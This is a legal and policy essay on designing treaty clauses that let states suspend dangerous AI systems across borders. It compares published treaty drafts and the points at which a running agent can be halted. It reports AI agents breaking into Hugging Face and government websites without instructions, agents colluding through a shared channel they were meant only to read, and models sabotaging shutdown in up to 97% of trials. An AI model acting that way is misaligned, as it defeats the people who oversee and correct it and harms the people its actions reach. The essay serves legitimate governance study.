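# Designing treaty clauses for emergency suspension of AI systems across borders

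## What an emergency suspension clause is, and the law without one

An emergency suspension clause is a treaty term in which states agree, before any emergency, that a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system on their territory will be halted quickly if another state or an international body requests it. The suspension is compulsory but temporary. It can apply to the system's training (the computing run that produces it), its operation or its availability to users. Suspension does not include deleting the system or banning it permanently.

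States have made comparable promises in older fields. Parties to some arms-control treaties admit foreign inspectors at short notice, and some states have agreed that another country's navy may board ships flying their flag. No treaty in force appears to contain a suspension clause for AI, though a few people have published draft AI treaties, including the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

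### One case, three states

Suppose a company in state C has built an AI agent, a system that pursues a task through many steps on its own and can run code and use other computers. The agent runs on machines the company rents in a data centre in state B. It begins breaking into hospital networks in state A and locks staff out of patient records and laboratory systems. Nobody in the three governments ordered this, and the company did not intend it.

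State A is the requesting state because it wants a system abroad suspended. State B is the host state because the computers running the system are there. State C is the developer state because the company that built the system has its seat there. The company and the data-centre firm are both operators because either could carry out an order to halt the agent.

The case is invented, though parts of it have happened. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), a post by Tsvetelina van Benthem on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, lists several incidents from this year. In July, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools. Other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents, and another broke into an Australian government website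 without instructions. So far, these incidents have involved only companies, or companies and governments. Van Benthem worries that a later one will involve two states.

### The working parts

A complete clause has seven parts, which come into play in this order:

1. The trigger is the set of facts, and the standard of proof for them, that must be met before anyone may order a suspension. A would have to show, to whatever certainty the treaty demands, that the agent is doing grave harm and that it runs in B.
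2. In the request, A sends its evidence to a named office in B, identifies the machines and states what it wants halted.
3. Somebody then decides whether the facts meet the trigger. The treaty may give that decision to A, to B or to an international body.
4. A default-consent timer fixes a period after which B's silence counts as agreement. Without one, a ministry that never answers has the same effect as a ministry that refuses.
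5. Execution is the halt itself, which an operator carries out.
6. On review, somebody checks whether the suspension was justified and whether it should continue. If it should not, restoration follows: the supervised return of the system to operation.
7. Compensation is due if the suspension was wrongful, meaning that it breached the clause, rested on inadequate or unfounded grounds, or went further than was needed.

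The parts of the clause depend on one another. B can accept a short timer if the trigger is strict and review is quick. If the trigger is loose, B will want a veto over the decision or a solvent party to cover its costs.

### Why A may not simply switch it off

Suppose A's cyber agency has located the machines and has a tool that would shut them down remotely. Even locating them would be difficult. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

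A still faces the question of jurisdiction, the legal power of a state over people and things. International law treats the power to make rules separately from the power to enforce them. A state can fairly easily make rules that apply to conduct abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute? (2025)*, a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes the principle that a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct with substantial effects on its territory. A may therefore make an attack on its hospitals a crime wherever the attacker is. But A's police may not arrest a suspect in B or seize a server there unless B agrees.

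A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held this in 1927 in the Lotus case, which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. In 1928, the arbitrator in the Island of Palmas case, a dispute between the Netherlands and the United States, described sovereignty over a territory as the exclusive right to exercise the functions of a state there. A state ordinarily gets permission to act on another's territory through that state's consent.

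State A can lawfully act within its own territory by disconnecting the hospitals, blocking traffic from State B and rebuilding the damaged systems from backups. These measures may be enough, but they leave the hospitals cut off from their own networks and the AI agent still running in State B, able to attack other targets.

It is unclear whether a shutdown command sent over the internet counts as exercising power in B, since nobody crosses a border and the hardware may survive intact. In *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), Corn and Taylor argue that such an operation need not be a breach. Both came from the American defence establishment, where Corn was the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that two firm rules bind states in cyberspace: the ban on the use of force, and the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, such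 as altering the votes in an election. Below those thresholds, they find too little state practice, and too little evidence that states regard themselves as legally bound, to treat sovereignty as a further rule that a state can break.

Corn and Taylor argue largely by comparison. If sovereignty were one hard rule, they reason, states could not have built such different regimes on it. Spies routinely enter foreign territory in secret, and international law does not prohibit espionage as such. Aircraft need consent to enter foreign airspace, ships may often pass through foreign territorial waters without it, and no state owns the space above its territory where satellites orbit. Corn and Taylor also cite the Lotus judgment's statement that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Their opponents can cite the same judgment, because it also denies a state power on foreign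 soil.

The opposing view appears in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the international law on cyber operations. Under its Rule 4, a state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes that state's territorial integrity or interferes with or usurps inherently governmental functions. Governments are similarly divided. Jeremy Wright, then the British Attorney General, said in 2018 that he could not derive from sovereignty a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. A year later, the French defence ministry took nearly the opposite position, treating a state's cyberattack on French systems as a breach of French sovereignty.

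A's remote shutdown looks most vulnerable on the second of the Tallinn grounds. It may cause no damage, but forcing a company to stop its business is the work of regulators and police, and in B that work belongs to B's own regulators and police. The United Kingdom designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and EJIL: Talk! raises the possibility that such a label affects how the duties derived from sovereignty apply. If A's tool also took down other tenants' medical systems in B and patients there died, the operation would be a use of force even on Corn and Taylor's reading.

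### What A can do today

A's foreign ministry can call B's, give it the addresses of the machines and request a halt. The request has legal weight, because a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states, and B can no longer plead ignorance once A has called. Verfassungsblog (2024) suggests that this obligation may extend to preventing harm from rogue autonomous systems. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says, a little more cautiously, that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow the development and deployment of AI agents on their territory. A friendly and well-organised B could respond the same day, but its duty is only to make an effort, with no deadline and no agreed standard of proof. Even if everyone acts in good faith, A can lose days if B wants evidence that A's intelligence services would prefer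 not to show, or if B's lawyers find that no minister has the power to shut down a private firm's machines.

Police and technical networks are quicker to reach. Under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, each party must keep a contact point open around the clock, every day, for urgent help with investigations. A's officers could reach a colleague in B within minutes, and that colleague could help with technical advice, preserving data, collecting evidence and searching for suspects. National computer emergency teams also exchange warnings, often informally. But the article gives A no right to have a system halted, and preserving data only keeps a record for a later prosecution while the system keeps running. The convention's core offences also require intent, so they are hard to apply to an AI agent acting on nobody's instructions. The network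 serves only the convention's parties, which do not include Russia or China.

A can also press the company directly, since whoever controls the machines can usually act soonest. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own evaluations on 28 July 2026, it terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. A's leverage over a foreign company depends on what that company stands to lose in A, such as customers, a bank account or a licence. C usually has more leverage. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* describes domestically headquartered data-centre operators as "jurisdictional hooks" for reaching activities abroad. Home governments can also act abruptly against AI developers, as when a US export-control directive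 in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. But a company may doubt A's evidence or, like OpenAI in July, not yet know that the agents are its own. If the agent has copied itself onto machines that the company does not rent, the company's cooperation is no longer enough. As Perez notes more generally, stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

The UN Security Council has the broadest formal power. Its decisions bind every UN member, and Article 41 of the UN Charter lists the interruption of communications among the measures it may order. It can act quickly, as it did in August 1990 when it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day of the invasion. But such a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers, so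 in the most likely real version of the example, C has a veto. Just Security describes the Council as often paralysed by geopolitical divides and notes that international law has no central enforcement machinery to replace it. Even if a resolution passed, B would still have to find the data centre and make the operator obey.

The last option is to act without B's consent, by a cyber operation or physical force. With the tools ready and the target known, this could take minutes or hours. Commercial data centres are within reach of weapons: *Who controls data controls the future* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and narrowly missed a third, in an attack unrelated to a runaway AI system. Lawyers have begun to ask whether the law would allow a state to use force against such a system. *Pacta sunt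 servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post by Future of Citizenship, discusses the international law on using force to stop rogue AI. A would probably start with self-defence, which requires an armed attack. Deaths in the hospitals might supply one, but the attacker is software that no state sent. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) maps the main approaches to attacks by non-state actors from another state's territory. One depends on whether the attack is attributable to a state. Another relies on Article 3(g) of the UN's Definition of Aggression, which covers a state that sends armed bands abroad or is substantially involved in their attacks. Neither helps A much if B had no part in the attack. A could still invoke the doctrine that a victim may strike where the territorial state is "unable or unwilling" to deal with the threat. Several states have invoked it against armed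 groups, but others reject it, and it is a poor fit for a host state that is merely slow to act.

Other grounds ask less of the facts, or promise less. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* considers three besides self-defence:

- Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, which a state takes to bring a wrongdoer back into line. A would first have to show that B had broken a duty, such as the duty of care. The agent's own conduct will not do, since Just Security regards the actions of AI agents as not directly attributable to a state.
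- Necessity needs no wrongdoer, which makes it the closest fit. A must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, must have no other way out, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of B. As long as B or the company could still stop the agent, A will struggle with the second condition.
- Retorsion covers acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. It needs no special justification, and the agent keeps running.

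The same paper warns that autonomous systems a state might use against the intruder seem unable at present to establish the facts on which these justifications depend. State A would also be judging its own case in the middle of the night, and State B could dispute every finding the next morning.

### What advance consent adds, and where it stops

A state gives advance consent when it agrees in a treaty, before any emergency, to a defined action on its territory. B could either promise to order the halt itself or allow A or an international body to act directly on machines in B.

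If B has allowed others to act, that largely resolves the dispute about sovereignty. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the standard UN text on the subject, an act is not wrongful towards a state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. Those limits therefore need careful drafting. If B agreed to the suspension of one system and A shuts down the whole data centre, A is in the same legal position as it would be without a treaty.

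At present, B can refuse A's request to halt a system and argue afterwards that it took reasonable care. If B has promised in a clause to do the halting itself, it must do so once the trigger is met. Refusing is then a breach, for which A can demand reparation and, if necessary, take countermeasures. The parties will also have agreed in advance on what counts as proof and who decides, the two questions most likely to cause delay on the first night of an emergency.

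A treaty binds only its parties, so if the company, or the agent itself, moves the system to a fourth state that never joined, A is left with the options it has today. Signing does not make a state a party either. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026; roughly, "Signing is easy, keeping to it is harder") reports that two years later the convention was still not in force. It needed five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and only the EU had deposited one. Signatories must meanwhile refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose, but they do not have to carry it out. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal review or new domestic rules, and this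 convention does not require anything as intrusive as switching off a system on demand.

B also needs a domestic law that lets an official order the halt. The treaty binds B as a state, but not the company whose staff would stop the machines. If B has no such law, it cannot use that as an excuse, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not let a state cite its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. A would then have a good legal claim against B, but the agent would still be running. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the United States has such a gap in its law, since neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control.

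## How published AI treaty drafts would stop a system

Published AI treaty drafts are mostly designed to prevent anyone from training more powerful systems. Few of their articles deal with halting a system already running in another country, so state A, with its hospitals locked, would find only parts of a suspension clause in them. Some of those parts are worth copying because they give figures for matters any clause would have to settle, such as how soon a host state must open a data centre to inspectors and how long an emergency rule lasts if nobody confirms it.

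### The first kill switches

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) first appeared in 2023, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit. It proposed an international laboratory called MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. MAGIC would be the only project in the world allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system. Regulators would watch AI development for danger, use an alarm to warn MAGIC and other officials, and then halt the training run or withdraw the released model. They would rehearse this periodically, timing themselves and checking whether they could reach developers and computing firms quickly.

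The alarm goes off when national or international regulators judge that risk has passed an acceptable level, but the paper doesn't specify which regulators decide. In the hospital case, A's regulators could find the risk unacceptable while B's regulators, who can reach the machines, do not.

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes a kill switch that works across borders. A world leader with evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power is catastrophically dangerous would share that evidence with other leaders, and every state would then shut down systems trained with a similar amount. ControlAI compares this with the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which carries a test message every hour. It suggests a drill in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who did not comply.

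The drill is useful because an operator that cannot stop its systems for five minutes on a date it has known for months will not manage it in an emergency. The switch itself is crude. If A presented evidence against one agent, every system of similar size would be shut down, including those in A, before anyone checked the evidence. That might suit a danger shared by every model above a certain size, but it is a poor response to one company's badly supervised agent.

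*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. States would regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

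Under Article IV, each state must prepare emergency plans and test them regularly. It must show that it can quickly halt dangerous development, for instance by stopping a training run just before or just after it reaches the limit, or stop a dangerous model from spreading by withdrawing the interface that outside programs use to access it. Article VIII adds a hotline between leaders and a duty to report evidence of danger.

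Suppose A and B have both joined the treaty. A's president calls B on the hotline, and B has a shutdown plan that its officials have rehearsed, but B still decides whether to use it. A could argue that the agent is illegal anyway, because Article II bans all "highly dangerous" systems and the definitions cover AI that poses severe risks to national security. No court or agency would rule on that argument, because Article XII lets the parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the treaty only commits states to talks about creating an agency.

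Article IV would still be a gain. A state can hardly demonstrate that it can halt a system if no official has the legal power to order the halt, a gap that Colgan and colleagues found in American law. The article would also take effect quickly, because the treaty needs only two ratifications.

### Pause orders and power cuts in the MIRI draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much more detailed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI-safety organisation, wrote it in 2025. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI writes that it is not well versed in international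 law and that its numbers are guesses.

An International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the ban. Its Executive Council would have fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would make nearly all decisions by majority, with no vetoes. A Director-General would head the technical staff.

Article IV prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts and hand over the training code. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is considered approved. The agency can extend this period any number of times by giving notice, though a state may appeal against excessive delay.

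This is a default-consent timer that works in the opposite direction from the one A needs, because the computers can run if the agency doesn't respond in time. The rule protects developers from a slow bureaucracy, but the unlimited extensions remove much of that protection.

The same article contains the draft's closest equivalent to a suspension. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause of one training run, or of a whole class of runs, until it deems it safe to continue. The host state has agreed in advance to comply. A state that discovers a run above the limits must also halt it without waiting for an order, and may let it resume only with the agency's approval.

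As drafted, though, a pause order would be easy to dispute. The article does not define worrisome behaviour or specify how sure the agency must be. It also does not name the organ that signs the order, and whether that was one Director-General or a majority of fifteen governments would matter a great deal to B. The pause has no end date. The article provides an appeal against slow approvals but none against a pause, and the general dispute procedure covers the conduct of other states, not the agency's.

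The greater problem for the hospitals is that a pause order applies to training, and the agent in B is already trained and in use. The agency could stop the company from training a successor while the agent itself kept running.

Article VII requires continuous monitoring of any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If the agency concludes that these methods cannot give enough assurance that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work, the chips must be turned off. Inspectors or other approved mechanisms then continually verify that they stay off.

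This reverses the usual burden of proof. The agency can act without evidence of wrongdoing if it lacks evidence of compliance, so a broken camera could in principle lead to a data centre being shut down. A shutdown also cuts off every customer using the affected hardware. If Anyone Builds It allows gentler measures, such as limits on chip speed or the bandwidth between chips, which would prevent large-scale training and leave ordinary services running. Article VII would help A only by accident, because the prohibited activity is mainly large-scale training. A data centre that could prove it was doing none would pass inspection even if the agent were still running there.

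### Getting in and getting an answer

If state A suspects a forbidden training run in state B and notifies B, Articles X and XI of the draft require B to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days of the notification. Scher and colleagues, whose later version keeps these periods, took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for such a reply. They chose five because digital developments spread quickly, but concede that even five may be too long.

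If B's answer does not satisfy A, or B does not answer, A can take the matter to the Executive Council. The draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline and does not treat silence as an admission.

A can also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, which a majority of the council must approve. B must grant access within 24 hours of the agency calling for the inspection, but the draft sets no deadline for the council's vote before that. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. This would catch someone driving away with a truckload of chips, but would do less about a model that an operator copied to another country over the network.

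Two rules make inspections less intrusive for B. Both B and the state that requested the inspection must approve the members of the inspection team, and the agency keeps lists of acceptable inspectors to prevent stalling. The agency may carry out no more than twenty challenge inspections a year on one state's territory, unless the council changes the limit.

An inspection gives inspectors access but does not stop any AI system. A halt would come later, if the council found that B had violated the treaty. The council could then require restrictions on B's AI activities, make B give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. It has no deadline for this decision.

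### Protective Actions

If A will not wait, it can turn to Article XII, which lets a state take what the draft calls Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is carrying out or about to begin activities aimed at superintelligence that break the rules. These actions include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate and should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

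The acting state applies these tests itself. The hardest is proving the developer's aim, because evidence of it would be difficult to obtain. Article II therefore treats any AI development that breaks the limits of Article IV without the agency's authorisation as an attempt to create superintelligence. The state would need to show that the training run was too big, but not what the developer intended.

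Once it has acted, or as soon as security permits, A must publish a statement. In it, A must explain the operation's purpose, identify the targets, give the conditions for stopping and promise to stop when they are met. The operation ends when the agency certifies that the activity has stopped, when A verifies that the other side has surrendered or destroyed the equipment, or when A itself decides that the threat has passed.

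The other parties agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that a strike was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same powers against A that it would use against any violator.

By signing, B would accept in advance that A may act on its territory, so A could act without asking B or waiting for a reply. But a missile strike would not be a suspension, because a destroyed building cannot be returned to service under supervision. Seizing the chips or sabotaging a training run might be reversible, but the draft has no procedure for restoration after those actions either. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and stretches it to pre-emptive action, so A would face the same dispute over what counts as an armed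 attack as it would without a treaty. States that have not joined the treaty would not have agreed to any of these terms.

Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states already act this way. They cite the Stuxnet software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Many agreements leave such threats unspoken. They argue that stating the threats openly improves deterrence and lets the drafters set limits on misuse. The argument has some force, since a rule that requires a public statement and a review is better than an unannounced attack with neither. But the review comes after the damage, and the reviewers cannot fully compensate B.

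Under the draft, a state may bomb a data centre over a forbidden training run, but it has no direct procedure for switching off an agent that attacks hospitals from a lawful data centre.

### An emergency rule that expires

Article III is less dramatic and perhaps more useful as a model. It lets the Director-General immediately change the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes, and it can approve the change by a majority of members present and voting.

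The article is about rules, but it could stop a particular system. If the Director-General lowered the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, a state hosting a run of 5 × 10²³ would have to halt it that day. One official could act within hours, and fifteen governments would then have a month to confirm the decision. If they did nothing, the old limit would return. This is close to what A and B might want from a suspension clause, because it would start quickly for A and could end automatically for B.

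### The version with two vetoes

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at MIRI, published a revised text that keeps most of the articles but changes who holds power. The Executive Council begins with the United States and China and may admit other members. It makes active decisions by consensus, and each member can veto any decision by the technical body.

Several of the earlier mechanisms work differently as a result:

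- The 30-day silence rule for training runs has gone. American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present at the site and approve each monitored run in writing, and either can refuse.
- The technical body can still order a pause, but Washington or Beijing can veto the order.
- A challenge inspection needs the agreement of both, where the earlier draft asked for a majority of fifteen. The host still has 24 hours to grant access.
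- The Director-General's emergency changes still lapse after 30 days, but either government can now block their renewal.
- The two governments can amend the treaty between themselves. Other parties may only make recommendations.

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would survive without the two leading AI powers and that fewer members can change the rules faster. That is plausible, and a pause that both governments supported would probably hold. But A would face the same problem it had at the Security Council. If the company comes from one of the two powers, or the data centre is there, that power can block the pause. If B is a smaller country, it has neither a vote nor a veto, but its data centres must still open within a day. The review of Protective Actions has the same problem, since a finding against an American strike would apparently need American agreement.

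Article VII now allows the technical body to monitor chips using hardware that would let the council disable them remotely if it could not verify compliance. This is closer to a remote suspension than anything in the earlier draft, because nobody in B would need to carry out an order. The article does not explain how B would get the chips switched on again. The technology is also not ready. The commentary cites an estimate of two to five years for secure versions of these on-chip controls and says that owners could probably get around the current ones.

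The commentary also mentions two ideas for deterring states from withdrawing, which the drafters left out of the treaty itself. The first is a pair of mutual kill switches, with which the United States and China could each shut off the other's clusters. The shutdown would be permanent, so it would go beyond suspension. The second is a licence built into every new chip, which would need regular approval from several states to keep working. The chips would stop if the other states, rather than the host, failed to respond. A version with short licences and automatic renewal after review could serve as a suspension mechanism, but the drafters do not develop it.

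Neither MIRI text was written to stop an agent that is already operating outside human control. Scher and colleagues write that their framework concentrates on training, and that controls on running models would require more invasive measures. They wanted to stop development before such controls became necessary. They also counted between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and accepted that states could not stop people from using those released openly. The incidents of 2026 involved models in use, so a clause drafted now would have to go beyond these drafts and cover running models.

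### Pausing on the advice of auditors

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, suggested a less sweeping arrangement, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes such as Britain's would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

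The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and several other governments had already set up such institutes, so the treaty could build on working laboratories instead of waiting for a new agency. It also ties a pause to what auditors find in a particular model, whereas ControlAI's switch applies to every model of a certain size. But the word "unacceptable" would be hard to apply. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers consider model testing an immature science, in which a change in the wording of a test can significantly alter the result. B's lawyers would use that to contest the auditors' findings.

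Published drafts differ widely on the computing threshold at which oversight should begin. Miotti's treaty starts at 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. The threshold determines how many companies could face a pause, and it has to be lowered over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

Under a longer plan that Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024, countries would first pass national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undermining those laws. That order would suit a suspension clause, which depends on the host state's domestic powers.

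### What the drafts leave blank

Under *If Anyone Builds It*, a training run is approved if the agency stays silent for 30 days, and a treaty amendment recommended by the council is approved if states stay silent for 90 days. But neither ControlAI's proposal nor any of the three treaty texts would treat B's failure to answer as the consent A needs for a suspension, although some agreements on boarding ships at sea do treat silence as consent.

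None of the four provides compensation for a wrongful suspension either. Scher and colleagues come closest, remarking that the American government could use its constitutional power to take private property, with payment, when it moves chips into monitored sites. That would cover an American owner whose chips its own government took, but not a company in B that lost a month's business to a mistaken order.

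| Draft and mechanism | Trigger | Decider | Timer | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: international kill switch | Evidence that systems at a given level of computing power are catastrophically dangerous | The leader with the evidence alerts the others, and all act | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Miotti: national emergency plans (IV) | Dangerous development, such as a run crossing 10²⁴ FLOP, or the spread of a dangerous model | Host state | Empty | Negotiation between states | Empty |
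| If Anyone Builds It: pause order (IV) | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviour in training | Agency | Empty for the pause; 30 days' silence by the agency approves a new run | Agency decides when training may resume | Empty |
| If Anyone Builds It: power-off (VII) | Too little assurance about how operators use the chips | Agency | Empty | Continual checks that the chips stay off | Empty |
| If Anyone Builds It: restrictions after a dispute (XI) | Violation of the treaty | Executive Council, by majority | 36 hours to acknowledge and 5 days to explain; silence has no set effect | Empty | Empty |
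| If Anyone Builds It: Protective Actions (XII) | Credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence | Acting state | Empty | Executive Council, afterwards | Empty |
| If Anyone Builds It: emergency rule change (III) | Security risk from waiting | Director-General | Lapses after 30 days without approval | Executive Council, by majority | Empty |
| Scher and colleagues: pause order (IV) | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviour in training | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Empty | Technical body decides when training may resume | Empty |
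| Scher and colleagues: remote deactivation (VII) | Failure to verify compliance | Executive Council, by consensus | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Scher and colleagues: Protective Actions (XII) | Credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence | Acting state | Empty | Executive Council, afterwards and apparently by consensus | Empty |

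## What is suspended and who carries it out

If an AI agent is attacking hospitals in state A, and A asks state B to suspend "the agent", the engineers who receive the order could read it in half a dozen ways. One engineer might close a single account, while another might cut power to a building. Their choice determines whether the attack stops and who else loses service.

An agent has two main parts, which often run on different companies' servers. The model is the trained network that produces text. A separate program gives it the task, reads its replies and carries them out. Perez explains that when a model "sends" an email, it only writes a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. That program is ordinary software, so a person can stop it by revoking a password or closing a connection, whatever the model writes next.

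Telling the model to stop is less dependable. Perez cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. These set-ups were artificial. On a benchmark of more realistic situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the kinds of misbehaviour measured. Even that is too high for an emergency, so a halt has to depend on controls the agent cannot reach.

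### Six things an order could name

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply. The table below sorts the options by what a suspension order might name. Cloud instances are rented virtual computers, and weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The speeds are rough inferences from how each control works.

| Object of the order | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | What may keep running |
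|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's online access to a model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Every customer's use of that model | The agent's program, with commands already issued, and any other model it can call |
| One customer's credentials | The company that issued them | Minutes, once it has identified the account | That customer's other work | The same agent through other accounts or tools |
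| Cloud instances | Customer or cloud company | Minutes, once it has found them | Other programs on those instances | Copies of the program elsewhere, and the model for its other users |
| A training run | Developer or data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Usually nothing in public use | Saved copies and earlier versions |
| A whole data centre | Data-centre operator or electricity supplier | Minutes for a power cut, longer for an orderly shutdown | Every tenant's services | Copies in other data centres |
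| Openly released weights | Download sites can remove the file; nobody can recall the copies | Hours for removal | New downloads, including harmless ones | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

The online access a developer provides is the easiest point of control to find and one of the hardest to use precisely. The June 2026 directive barred only foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had ninety minutes to take Fable down. An operator can carry out a narrow order only if its systems can distinguish the targeted users or uses from the rest. If A asks the developer to block "attacks on hospitals" and the developer cannot tell those from other traffic, it may have to cut off all its customers.

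Revoking one customer's credentials does far less collateral damage, but an agent that loses one tool may retry, switch to another or route the task through a different channel. In the attack on Hugging Face, an order against one account would also have left hundreds of others at work. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify, and about 700 joined the attack. Perez treats this shared channel as another place to intervene and found no law that covers it.

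The cloud instances are the natural target when A knows the network addresses of the machines but not who built the agent. Shutting them down stops the agent, though someone can restart it on another company's machines. The model stays available to its other users, which is an advantage if the fault lies in one customer's set-up but a weakness if it lies in the model.

The effect of an order to halt a training run depends largely on how the order defines "halt". In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. That may have been a reasonable precaution, but a company ordered to "halt development"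 could do the same and claim to have complied. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was more exact: its "full shutdown" covered the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control.

Shutting down a whole data centre is the least selective form of suspension, but also one of the most practical. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for different ways of restricting AI. It gives the highest rating, meaning no technological hurdles, to data-centre controls such as kill switches for chips or limits on the connections between them. Controls built into the chips or applied through software get the lowest rating, meaning that the technology lacks even working prototypes. The ratings are preliminary and mainly concern planned restrictions, and the paper covers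 emergency shutdown in an appendix. Still, they suggest that a clause drafted now would have to rely more on people at the site than on remote switches.

The cost of such a halt rises quickly with its size. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts containment measures into three classes by severity:

- Class 0 includes automated kill switches and the isolation of particular systems.
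- Class 1 includes shutting down networks and denying a system computing power.
- Class 2 includes shutting down power supplies and production, or coordinated shutdowns across several countries.

Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power could directly affect people on life support. If B cut power to protect A's patients, it would endanger its own. According to Perez, a power cut may also destroy the logs that investigators need. It also has no effect on commands the agent has already sent to other systems.

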